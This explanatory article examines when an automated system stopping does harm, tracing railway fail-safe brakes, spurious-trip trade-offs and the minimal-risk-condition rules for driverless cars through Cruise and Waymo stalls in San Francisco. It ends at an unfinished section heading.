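# When stopping an AI or automated system causes harm

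## Why stopping can be dangerous

Most automated systems stop when something goes wrong. A lift halts between floors when the power fails, a refinery unit closes its valves when a pressure reading climbs too high, and a driverless car brakes and waits when its software cannot work out how to proceed. Usually this causes a delay and hurts nobody, but in some places and at some times stopping does harm. On 20 December 2025, during a blackout in San Francisco, a driverless Waymo taxi blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted the location to Waymo's chief executive from the city's emergency department, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo's cars request guidance from a remote team when they cannot tell how to proceed, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*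 (2025) explains, and that evening many of them stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

### The brake that applies itself

Engineers had good reasons for making "stop" the default response to a fault, as the railway brake shows. In early air brakes, the driver applied the brakes by sending compressed air down a pipe. If a hose burst, the train had no brakes, and the driver might not find out until they were needed. George Westinghouse reversed this in his automatic brake. Air pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and every carriage carries its own reservoir of air to put them on. Any drop in pressure stops the train, and ASME, the American engineers' society, gives the example of a train that separates. The fault has the same effect as the driver's command, so the train stops even if nobody has noticed the fault.

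British railway companies were reluctant to adopt automatic brakes, and Hansard records a debate on the subject in Parliament in 1879. An MP named Baxter told the Commons that officials had investigated 1,234 railway accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that efficient brakes might have prevented 952 of them or made them less severe. Hick, a director of the London and North Western Railway, replied that the automatic brakes then on offer were very uncertain in their action and would some day lead to an accident. Another member, Beckett-Denison, said that getting a brake off the wheels was a very different matter from getting it on. The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 eventually required passenger trains to have brakes that applied themselves on failure. *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T* (Peacock, 1968) cites that Act and observes that railway brakes had a large element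 of "fail-safe" in them, though nobody had ever defined the quality precisely.

Much of a stopped train's safety comes from outside the train. Under the block system, signalmen admit one train at a time to each section of line, so a train that halts without warning has a protected stretch of track behind it. The 1889 Act dealt with the block system and the self-applying brake in the same section. Ten years earlier Knowles, another defender of the London and North Western, had told the Commons that the block system did more for the public's safety than continuous brakes would. He was arguing against compulsion, but he had a point about the protection the block system gave.

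Stopping is a safe default only if the stopped state is stable without further effort, harmless to others, and easy to leave. A train stopped on level track behind working signals is stable and harmless. It is also fairly easy to restart, though a long train may need eight to ten minutes to refill its air reservoirs before it can rely on its brakes again. On a steep slope, the stopped train is less stable because the air that holds the brakes on eventually leaks away, so the crew must set hand brakes.

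City streets have no equivalent of the railway block system, which keeps other trains away from a stopped one. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) traces driverless cars' habit of stopping to the assumption that less movement means less risk of an accident. It points out that this also assumes everyone else on the road can adapt to a stationary vehicle. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) identifies further problems. A stop on the shoulder may be acceptable at first but become unsafe as the surrounding traffic changes. The rules it examines, from the European Union, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, require the car to reach a stop that keeps risk low, but largely leave open how it should move on from there.

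### Two kinds of error

A system that can stop itself can make two kinds of error: it can keep running when it should have stopped (a failure to stop), or stop when nothing dangerous was happening (a false stop). In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand similarly distinguish between a safety system that "does not perform on demand" and one that "performs without a demand". Engineers of plants and power grids usually call a false stop a spurious trip.

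Reducing a system's failures to stop tends to increase its false stops, and vice versa. Suppose a single gas detector can shut down a plant, but occasionally misses a leak because it is dirty or dead. The owners add a second detector and let either one trigger the shutdown. A leak now goes unnoticed only if both detectors are out of order, so failures to stop become much rarer. But either detector can now raise a false alarm, so false stops become about twice as frequent. If the owners instead require both detectors to agree, false stops become rare, but one dead detector is enough for a leak to go unnoticed. Lundteigen and Rausand state as a general rule that the safer a system of this kind is against missed dangers, the more prone it is to false stops.

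A plant can reduce the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms by using three detectors and requiring any two to agree. It can then tolerate one dead detector and also one that gives a false alarm, though it needs a third device. This does not help if a single cause triggers a false alarm in two detectors together, as when reflected sunlight sets off two fire detectors. A more accurate detector can make both errors rarer. For any given detector, though, somebody has to choose the reading at which it triggers, and moving that threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common.

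If a train's brakes engage whenever they lose air pressure, every leaking hose stops the train, whether or not there is danger ahead. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes these false stops as a side effect of fail-safe design and recommends that designers estimate how often they will happen.

Safety standards have been slow to treat false stops as a hazard. IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a fault that triggers a needless shutdown as a "safe failure" because the equipment ends up in its safe state. OREDA, a collection of reliability data from the oil and gas industry, classes the same event as critical, but because of the lost production. Lundteigen and Rausand give two counterexamples to the "safe" label. An airbag can inflate while the car is being driven, and a valve can close without cause on the outlet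 of a separator, the vessel that separates oil, gas and water on an oil platform. Fluid then keeps flowing into the separator but cannot get out through the closed valve.

How far to reduce either error depends on how often real danger arises and how much harm each error does. Justified stops can also cause harm. A driverless car whose main sensor has failed is right to stop, but if it stops across the entrance of a fire station, it blocks the fire engines just as much as a car that stopped for no reason.

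### Where the system ends up

A system's fallback state is the condition it enters when it can no longer do its normal job. A car might park at the kerb, a power station might reduce its output, and an airliner's pilots might take manual control after the autopilot disconnects. Stopping is one of several fallback states, and engineers classify systems partly by whether they can stop safely.

A fail-safe system, such as a lift, shuts down when a fault occurs. Tension in the lift's cable keeps brakes away from the guide rails in the shaft, so if the cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails and hold the lift in place. The people inside may have to wait an hour for someone to get them out, but they do not fall.

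A fail-operational system keeps an essential function running despite a fault. An aircraft in flight needs this because it cannot stop safely. Its designers therefore provide more than one engine and several flight computers, so that if one fails, the aircraft can still reach a runway. This requires extra equipment, as well as work to show that the backups will not fail along with the parts they replace.

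Engineers do not use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) compares definitions across the literature on cars and several other fields. Some writers use "fail-operational" for a car that works normally after a fault, while others use it for a car that keeps only the core functions it needs to reach a defined stopping condition. Many papers use the terms without defining them. The International Atomic Energy Agency is more careful than most, since it calls a component fail-safe only with respect to a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. A lift, for example, is fail-safe against a broken cable, but not against a fire in the building if it halts between floors.

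Stolte and colleagues also adopt the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer controlling it. A flight computer that detects its own fault and shuts down cleanly has not yet made the aircraft safe. Their taxonomy therefore calls a system fail-safe only if it maintains a safe state after giving up its function, and fail-unsafe if a fault leaves it unable to do so. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies these definitions to remotely driven cars that lose their connection. It distinguishes the safe state from the "minimal risk condition", the regulators' term for the stopped state an automated vehicle reaches when it gives up driving, which may still carry more risk than anyone has agreed to accept. By this standard, a car that follows its shutdown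 procedure perfectly but stops in a fast lane at night can count as fail-unsafe.

A common-cause stop happens when many units stop at once because they share a fault, a signal or a dependency. Suppose a company's delivery vans pull over whenever they lose contact with its server. This is sensible behaviour for each van, and one van at the kerb causes no trouble, but when the server fails, every van in the city pulls over in the same minute. Spare copies of a part do little to prevent this if they share the same weakness. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, which found that it could not reach very low failure rates by adding identical equipment alone and so called for variety, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs.

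### Four ways a stop does harm

The San Francisco taxi did harm by blocking other vehicles. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 showed video of fire trucks and city buses stuck behind Waymo's cars. Such an obstruction mostly hurts people who have nothing to do with the stopped machine, and a designer who considers only the safety of the car and its passengers will overlook them. Tandon and colleagues argue that the fallback behaviour of current driverless cars can lower the risk to the vehicle while neglecting the people who have to get round it. The harm also depends heavily on where and when the car stops. A car that is only a nuisance when it blocks a lane at noon may keep an ambulance from reaching a patient an hour later.

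A stop can also take away a service that somebody needs. When an insulin pump suspends delivery or a ventilator switches itself off after an internal error, the injury grows with time, over hours for the pump and over minutes for the ventilator. The designer therefore has to ask how long the user can manage without the machine and whether anyone will notice in time, whereas for a machine that might cause an obstruction, the important question is where it stops. A machine that provides a needed service may have to be able to keep working after a fault (fail-operational), or a person with a substitute may have to be close by.

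Stopping and restarting can themselves be risky. Hard emergency braking can lock the wheels of a train's empty wagons, making them slide and overheat. The wheels may then fracture, which can derail the train. In process plants, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists stress on equipment and hazards during restoration among the consequences of a false trip. A plant that runs steadily for months passes through unusual temperatures and pressures as it shuts down and again as it restarts, so a false trip exposes it to both transitions without providing any protection. Kröger and Brettin note that a driverless car that moves off after standing for a while can confuse drivers who had taken it for a fixed obstacle. They add that a remote operator who tries to improve the car's position may lose the connection halfway and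 leave it somewhere worse.

Finally, many units may stop together, which can do far more damage than the same number of separate stops. Every arrangement for dealing with stopped machines has a limit, such as the number of remote staff, tow trucks or metres of free kerb, and a fleet may exhaust them all. Kröger and Brettin, who otherwise discuss only private cars, warn that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles at once. According to Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, thought that during the San Francisco stalls the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at the same time. The stalls did not look to him like a software failure in the cars themselves. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," he said, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake would give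 the cars good reason to stop at the same moment that it sent out every fire engine in the city.

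## Where a driverless car should stop when it cannot go on

Regulators in California, the European Union and the United Nations share much of their vocabulary for driverless cars with SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International, a society of vehicle and aerospace engineers, meant it to describe driving automation rather than to set requirements, and nobody has to follow it. But the European definition of a safe stop closely resembles the one in J3016, which is loose.

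### Who deals with the fault

The "dynamic driving task" is what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing when and where to go. An automated driving system performs the whole task, though usually only within its "operational design domain", the conditions its makers designed it for, such as one city in dry weather.

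Sooner or later a sensor fails, or the car meets conditions it wasn't designed for. The response to such an event is called the "fallback". A human who takes over may keep driving if the car still works. An automated system that performs the fallback has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

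J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system is responsible for the fallback. A level 3 system might drive by itself in motorway traffic, but somebody has to be ready to take over. If a radar fails, the system signals that person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Some level 3 cars can pull onto an empty shoulder without help, but they are still level 3 if they need a person when there is no shoulder. The level depends on what the makers designed the system to do, so a level 4 car that botches one stop is still level 4.

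A cruder response, the "failure mitigation strategy", is for the vehicle to brake to a controlled stop in its path. This happens if the person in a level 3 car never answers the request to take over, or if a catastrophic fault disables the driving system. SAE International does not count this as reaching a minimal risk condition, because the driving system did not bring it about. Two identical cars stopped in the same lane with their hazard lights flashing may therefore be classified differently.

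### What must still work

After a fault, a car might carry on in a limited way, leave the road, pull onto the shoulder, stop in its lane or brake at once. Each option generally requires less working equipment than the one before it, but leaves the car in a worse place.

A car that has lost one of several overlapping sensors can often carry on more slowly, in what engineers call limp-home mode. It still needs steering, brakes, a motor, a computer that can plan, and a view in every relevant direction. It also needs self-checks good enough to confirm that the rest of its equipment works. Slowing down makes up for a shorter view, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

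Leaving the road altogether, for a car park or the company's depot, gets the car out of everyone's way. But the equipment that still works must keep working for minutes rather than seconds, and the car must be able to determine its position and navigate there. SAE International allows it to drive outside its usual domain for a while to make the trip.

Pulling onto the shoulder is quicker, but the car has to see beside and behind itself to change lanes, and has to confirm that the shoulder is empty and wide enough. It also needs working steering, and either a working motor or enough speed to coast. A car that fails to detect something around it can do serious harm while pulling over. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a Cruise robotaxi that stopped after a collision in October 2023 and then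 moved again, dragging a pedestrian 20 feet.

To stop in its lane, a car needs brakes, a view ahead and, on a bend, steering and some way to follow the lane. The proposal for an international standard in BSI's *Intelligent transport systems* covers both an "in-lane stop" and a "straight stop". A car that has lost its steering can still make a straight stop, which may be tolerable on a straight road but will take the car out of its lane on a curve.

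A car can brake immediately using only its brakes, some stored power and a simple controller. It needs no cameras or map, so this is the natural last resort when the main computer fails. The danger is that another vehicle will hit the car from behind. According to research cited by the California State Assembly, 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure covers all kinds of driving, so it does not measure the danger of fallback stops, but it suggests that other drivers often fail to stop in time behind these cars.

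The fault that makes a fallback necessary may also disable the equipment the fallback needs. SAE International gives the example of a level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. A car that must reach the shoulder after any single failure also needs backup steering, braking and sensing. This backup equipment costs money, and a manufacturer can leave some of it out if it lets the car stop in its lane instead.

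### Does a stop in the lane count?

SAE International's J3016 is inconsistent about whether a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its lane. In its description of level 4, reaching the condition may mean stopping in the current path of travel. But its description of level 3 includes cars that can reach the condition only when there is a free shoulder, which makes little sense if stopping in the lane is enough.

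Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In an essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), he distinguishes the condition a particular car can reach from the condition people should expect it to reach. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, even a perfect driver might be unable to reach the shoulder, so people can expect only that the car will stop in its lane with its flashers on. The same is true when a blizzard blocks a narrow road for every vehicle on it. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do. Smith concludes that the driving system has nevertheless failed in this case, because the shoulder is available and the rest of the vehicle works.

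Smith concludes from these cases that, at a minimum, the car should stop outside any active lane unless its surroundings, or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevent it. A level 4 label would then be a promise that the system will reliably do this. Smith accepts that the system will sometimes fail, and does not think every failure deserves blame or means the label was wrong.

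The best argument for the floor is that the definition of level 4 is circular without it. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the car can reach, then every car that stops has reached one. A system that always halts in its lane when its human fails to respond would count as level 4, although this has long been the standard example of level 3. A badly designed car would also have to meet a lower standard than a well-designed one, because it can do less.

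Smith returned to the subject in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. He wrote that a car is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for remote assistance, or if it reaches a minimal risk condition. If it would simply pause in an active lane "in a way that a human driver would not", level 3 is arguably the better label. He had written earlier that he did not know which description fitted Waymo's system. The label matters because a level 3 car needs someone ready to take over, and a passenger in the back of a robotaxi does not have that role.

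There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition flexible. SAE International's first principle for J3016 is that it should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and a minimum standard would look much like a requirement. The best place to stop also varies. A motorway may have a wide shoulder, while a city street may be lined with parked cars. The British standards body BSI notes in its definition, *Minimal risk condition* (2023), that the form of the condition depends heavily on where the system operates. More detailed documents can give the specifics. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) tried to do this by tying the car's behaviour to road and vehicle conditions.

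Smith's version of the floor would not require half-blind cars to make dangerous lane changes. The car that hit the deer should still stop in its lane if that is the safest thing it can do, and the engineers should record a failure. Smith himself raises a more serious difficulty, which is deciding where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator might belong to either, particularly in a robotaxi whose makers designed all its parts together. If a manufacturer could blame the vehicle for whatever its software could not do, the floor would have little effect. Still, J3016 already relies on the same boundary when it treats failure mitigation as a vehicle function, so Smith's proposal does not introduce the problem.

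Neither version deals directly with obstruction, because both measure a stop by the risk of a crash. The British definition is broader because it refers to the risk of "a collision or other loss". Smith's floor would help indirectly, since a car outside the active lanes is less likely to be in the way.

Smith warned that J3016 might soon replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", a change he regretted. "Minimal" suggests that the car has reached the least risky state available, whereas "mitigated" suggests only that it has reduced the risk somewhat. The new term arguably fits better, since the existing definition refers only to reducing risk. The 2021 edition is still in use, but a joint revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is under way. The German standards body DIN lists the revision as a committee draft on its project page, *Taxonomy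 and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

### What European and UN rules require

European law is stricter than J3016 about where the car should stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, requires a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop "in the safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and the road. The car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless the failure is severe. From 100 km/h, a stop at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres, roughly twice the distance of an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. The gentler stop gives drivers behind more time to react. The car must also signal the manoeuvre to its passengers and to other road users.

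The phrase "safest possible" still allows the argument that Smith wants to rule out. If a fault has damaged the brakes or steering, the regulation requires the car to take its "remaining performance" into account during the manoeuvre. That is sensible for a damaged car, but the regulation does not specify whether the manufacturer should have fitted enough backup equipment for the car to reach somewhere better.

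The European rule also allows a car to leave its minimal risk condition only once its own checks, or an operator on board or at a distance, have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. As an exception, if the car has stopped somewhere awkward, an operator may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever still works. The driving system stays in control throughout, so this isn't possible if the system itself has failed.

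The UN's vehicle forum adopted its own rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force as a binding regulation. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by then. The rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's own safety case, safety management and monitoring of cars in service, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

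These rules use the new term. Amendments summarised in May 2026 by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The rules set out when a car must reach that condition, but according to a proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they do not specify how it should get there or what the end state should be. In the proposal, the expected end state is a full stop with the parking brake on. How the car reaches that stop is expected to vary with the situation and with "system capabilities", which Smith wants to keep out of the definition.

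In April 2026, SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a firmer rule. A car leaving its operational domain would have to aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human ready to take over. A second proposal, SAE International's *ADS* (2026), points to a gap in the duty to report failures. A manufacturer need not report a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops across the entrance to a fire station could therefore go unreported under this heading. The drafting group has also left remote assistance for later, though waiting for remote help is one of the main reasons robotaxis stand still.

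According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new national standard requires the system in a level 3 car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the human does not take over, and to be capable of changing lanes to do it. A system that can only stop in its lane therefore does not comply. J3016 requires less of a level 3 car. The Chinese standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

### A car that switched itself off

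All these definitions assume that something still controls the car while it stops. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California after its driving system shut down unnecessarily. According to an account of the federal investigation quoted by the California State Assembly, one of the car's diagnostic checks could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a mismatch in the car's location. Such discrepancies arise because computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so two calculations of the same position can differ very slightly. In a rare combination of errors, the driving system turned itself off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

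The software shut down because of a false location error, but the car kept moving. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, and even a level 3 system is supposed to give an alert human longer than that to take over. A real location error would have justified a response, but not a shutdown, which removed the steering before anything had stopped the car. Slowing down while following the lane markings would have given the software time to check the location reading against other sensors.

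Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. California withdrew the company's permit and reinstated it by late 2022, on condition that a safety driver was in the car. European rules now account for a similar mistake in self-parking cars. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a self-parking car that seems to have left its permitted area because of a brief location error may carry on once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

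Since 28 April 2026, California has required manufacturers to explain how their driving systems reach a minimal risk condition. For a car without a driver, they must also explain how it will come to a controlled stop if the system has failed too badly to reach that condition. Pony.ai's car needed a way to do this. In writing the explanation, a manufacturer may discover that a single faulty check can leave the car moving with nothing in control.

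The California State Assembly's summary of this duty mentions no minimum standard, so a company might fulfill the duty by writing that its cars stop in their lane. But the state will be able to compare the descriptions with what happens on the road, because the same regulations require companies to report each immobilization, including the speed limit and how many minutes the car stood there. Cars that reach the shoulder will not appear in those reports, so they alone cannot show how much safer the shoulder is.

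## Cruise's stalled cars in San Francisco, 2022 and 2023

California began requiring companies to report stalled driverless cars almost four years after San Francisco first noticed the problem. In late May 2022, managers at the city's emergency department saw that people were calling 911 about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes. Most of the cars belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). In June 2022 the state allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers in 30 cars, at night and in part of the city.

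### What the city counted

The city learned of 92 incidents between 29 May and the end of December 2022, according to *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a filing by its transport agency, the SFMTA. The large majority involved Cruise. The stops lasted from a few minutes to hours, and callers described drivers mounting the pavement to get past. In 15% of cases, several Cruise cars stopped together and blocked more than one lane. About 88% of the incidents happened on streets with public transport, and 70% on the 12% of streets where most severe and fatal crashes occur. A stopped car obstructs more traffic on busy streets like these, but people are also more likely to report it.

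The largest early stall was on Gough Street on 28 June 2022, when 13 Cruise cars stopped near one junction and blocked several lanes. Staff had to remove them manually, which took hours. Cruise attributed all 13 stops to a poor connection between the cars and their remote advisers. In March 2023 Cruise and GM told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that nothing on a similar scale had happened since. Within two months, groups of eight or more cars stalled on two consecutive days, according to records that the City and County of San Francisco (2023) sent to NHTSA.

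By 16 August 2023 the city had logged 431 incidents involving Cruise's driverless cars. Most were unexpected stops, but the total also includes bad driving, such as failing to give way. Cruise was running many more cars by then, so the rise in incidents does not show that each car had become less reliable.

The fire department wrote about 50 reports of incidents with driverless cars between January and early August 2023. *Safety Issues Regarding Driverless AV Interactions with First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) sorted them by type for state regulators. In some, a stopped car blocked a crew on its way to an emergency, or blocked the way in or out of a fire station. In others, a moving car entered the scene of an operation, behaved unpredictably nearby, or hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. The reports cover Waymo as well as Cruise. According to Mission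 Local (2023), the department first filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports but had renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" by June.

On 16 May 2023, three Cruise cars blocked access to Fire Station 36. On 26 July, another drove into the scene of a fire, and directing it out took 30 minutes. Two days later, firefighters needed 17 minutes to clear a car that had partly blocked a lane beside a parked fire engine. Firefighters could have waved a human driver out of the way, but they often could not speak to a Cruise car from outside. They had to relay messages over the city's emergency radio to a remote adviser, who might then need to communicate with the car several times. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators at a hearing that it was not her department's job to "babysit" the vehicles (Kerr, 2023).

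### What the city could not know

The city could not tell from complaints how often the cars stopped. Many stops happened late at night, when few people were around, and police officers and traffic controllers rarely had time to write reports. When state regulators asked how many unexpected stops had occurred, Nicholson and colleagues answered, "SF doesn't know." The companies did not disclose the number. Cruise had told NHTSA how many cars it retrieved per 1,000 miles and how quickly its crews arrived, but the public version of its answers omitted both figures.

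At the same hearing, on 7 August 2023, Cruise said its staff had made 177 unexpected retrievals between 1 January and 18 July, nearly one a day, and that each had taken 14 minutes on average. The count left out cars that blocked a lane and then drove off by themselves. Cruise had told NHTSA that it did not keep data on such stops for long. The City and County of San Francisco also objected that Cruise had not explained when it started timing. If it started only after deciding to send someone, the street was blocked for longer than 14 minutes on average. Cruise's internal target was ten minutes, which the city considered useless to a fire crew or a heart attack patient.

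Cruise maintained that stopping was an appropriate and safe response when its cars had difficulty. In the summer of 2023, one of its cars, with a television reporter on board, stood for 20 minutes diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue, a road that carries more than 100,000 vehicles a day. Cruise said that stopping was better than making several lane changes and that the car had met "an unexpected construction zone", although the construction had started in late 2020. SFMTA had already responded to the general argument that stopping is safe, saying that avoiding an imminent crash by stopping does not prove that a car drives safely if its own driving created the danger.

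The strongest evidence on Cruise's side came from the federal regulator, NHTSA. Its *ODI Resume* (2022), which opened an investigation in December 2022, listed the dangers of immobilized cars: passengers might have to get out in traffic, other drivers might swerve into oncoming lanes, and emergency vehicles might arrive late. When the investigation closed in August 2024, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) reported that none of the immobilizations it had reviewed led to a crash or an injury, and that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether its hazard lights came on. The stalls evidently caused few collisions, but NHTSA published no finding on delays to emergency vehicles, the fire department's main complaint.

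### A week in August

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to expand its operations to the whole city, at all hours, with no limit on fleet size. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had said in July that San Francisco had room for several thousand of the company's cars.

The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped on narrow streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. Others stalled several miles away near Golden Gate Park, as crowds left a music festival. Fortune (2023) reported that a police officer drove one of those away but could not get control of the rest, and the street had to close. Cruise said that the festival had overloaded the wireless network and delayed its connection to the cars.

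On 14 August a human driver hit a pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. According to TechSpot's summary of the fire department's report, two Cruise cars had stopped in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and a police car in another lane had to move before the ambulance could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. The fire department said the delay contributed to a "poor outcome", according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, reproduces The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023), but now heads the case with a statement that later reports cleared Cruise of fault. The case is weak evidence that a stalled robotaxi caused a death,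 though people often cite it that way.

A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to hospital. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed, as Hetzner (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*. The cut was voluntary because the department's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, and it had no rule that let it order a smaller fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

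### Stopping a car on purpose

On 16 August Cruise changed its explanation for North Beach and blamed a pedestrian, according to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023). Cruise said the person had deliberately touched one of its cars, which had responded as it would to a crash, and that the overloaded network had affected only the cars near the park. If Cruise was right, a person with no equipment had started a jam in a whole neighbourhood. City officials were doubtful, because cars had stopped on two streets and it was not obvious how one touch could have blocked both.

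Activists used a similar method that year, placing traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars, which then stayed where they were, according to the California State Assembly's account of immobilizations. This was an early kind of malicious stop. The activists did not have to break anything or hack the software, because the car would not drive with a cone on its hood and could not remove it. Cruise could have made its cars less sensitive to objects on the hood or to a light touch, which would have reduced false stops but increased the risk of failing to stop for a person.

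### The pullover of 2 October 2023

Seven weeks after the North Beach stall, a Cruise car hit a person, who landed at least partly on its hood. Cruise commissioned two outside reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The reports are detailed but not fully independent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

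At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. As she walked through the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5 to 13 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph, and its driver later fled.

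The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, about 21 feet in front of it. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment. The car sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. When Cruise released the reports, it still wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either kept a car still after a collision or pulled it out of traffic, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed. The woman had hit the front bumper and gone under the left front wheel, but the software registered a side impact and made the car pull over. The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later with her underneath.

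The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one of its front wheels began to spin. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and slowed the car to a stop, still without recognising that there was a person under it. Otherwise, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

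The pullover could not have helped, because the car was already in the lane nearest the kerb. According to Cruise's published findings, a mapping error kept the software from recognising this.

On 2 October the car should have stayed in its lane and blocked it, although after a year of stalls it would have been natural to want cars that got out of the way by themselves. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking. A car that pulls over to reach a minimal risk condition needs accurate information about its surroundings, and a collision is likely to make that information unreliable. In this case the car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors just before the impact.

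A short wait would have given Cruise's remote staff time to intervene. They connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear that it had hit someone, but by then it was pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote help after any collision it detects, and that it not move until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. If cars must stay put after every apparent collision, anyone can block a street by slapping one, and the wait will be longest when the network is overloaded. Even so, wrongly pulling over can cripple someone in seconds, which is worse than wrongly blocking a lane that can usually be cleared in minutes.

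Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier strandings encouraged Cruise to make its cars move off so readily after a collision. The dates give this little support, because the recall covers software from as early as 26 October 2021, seven months before the first 911 calls. Cruise may have adjusted the response later, though. The company said the manoeuvre was meant to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption", so keeping traffic moving was at least one of its aims.

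Cruise estimated that a similar error with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would have stayed stopped in the same circumstances.

### The end of the service

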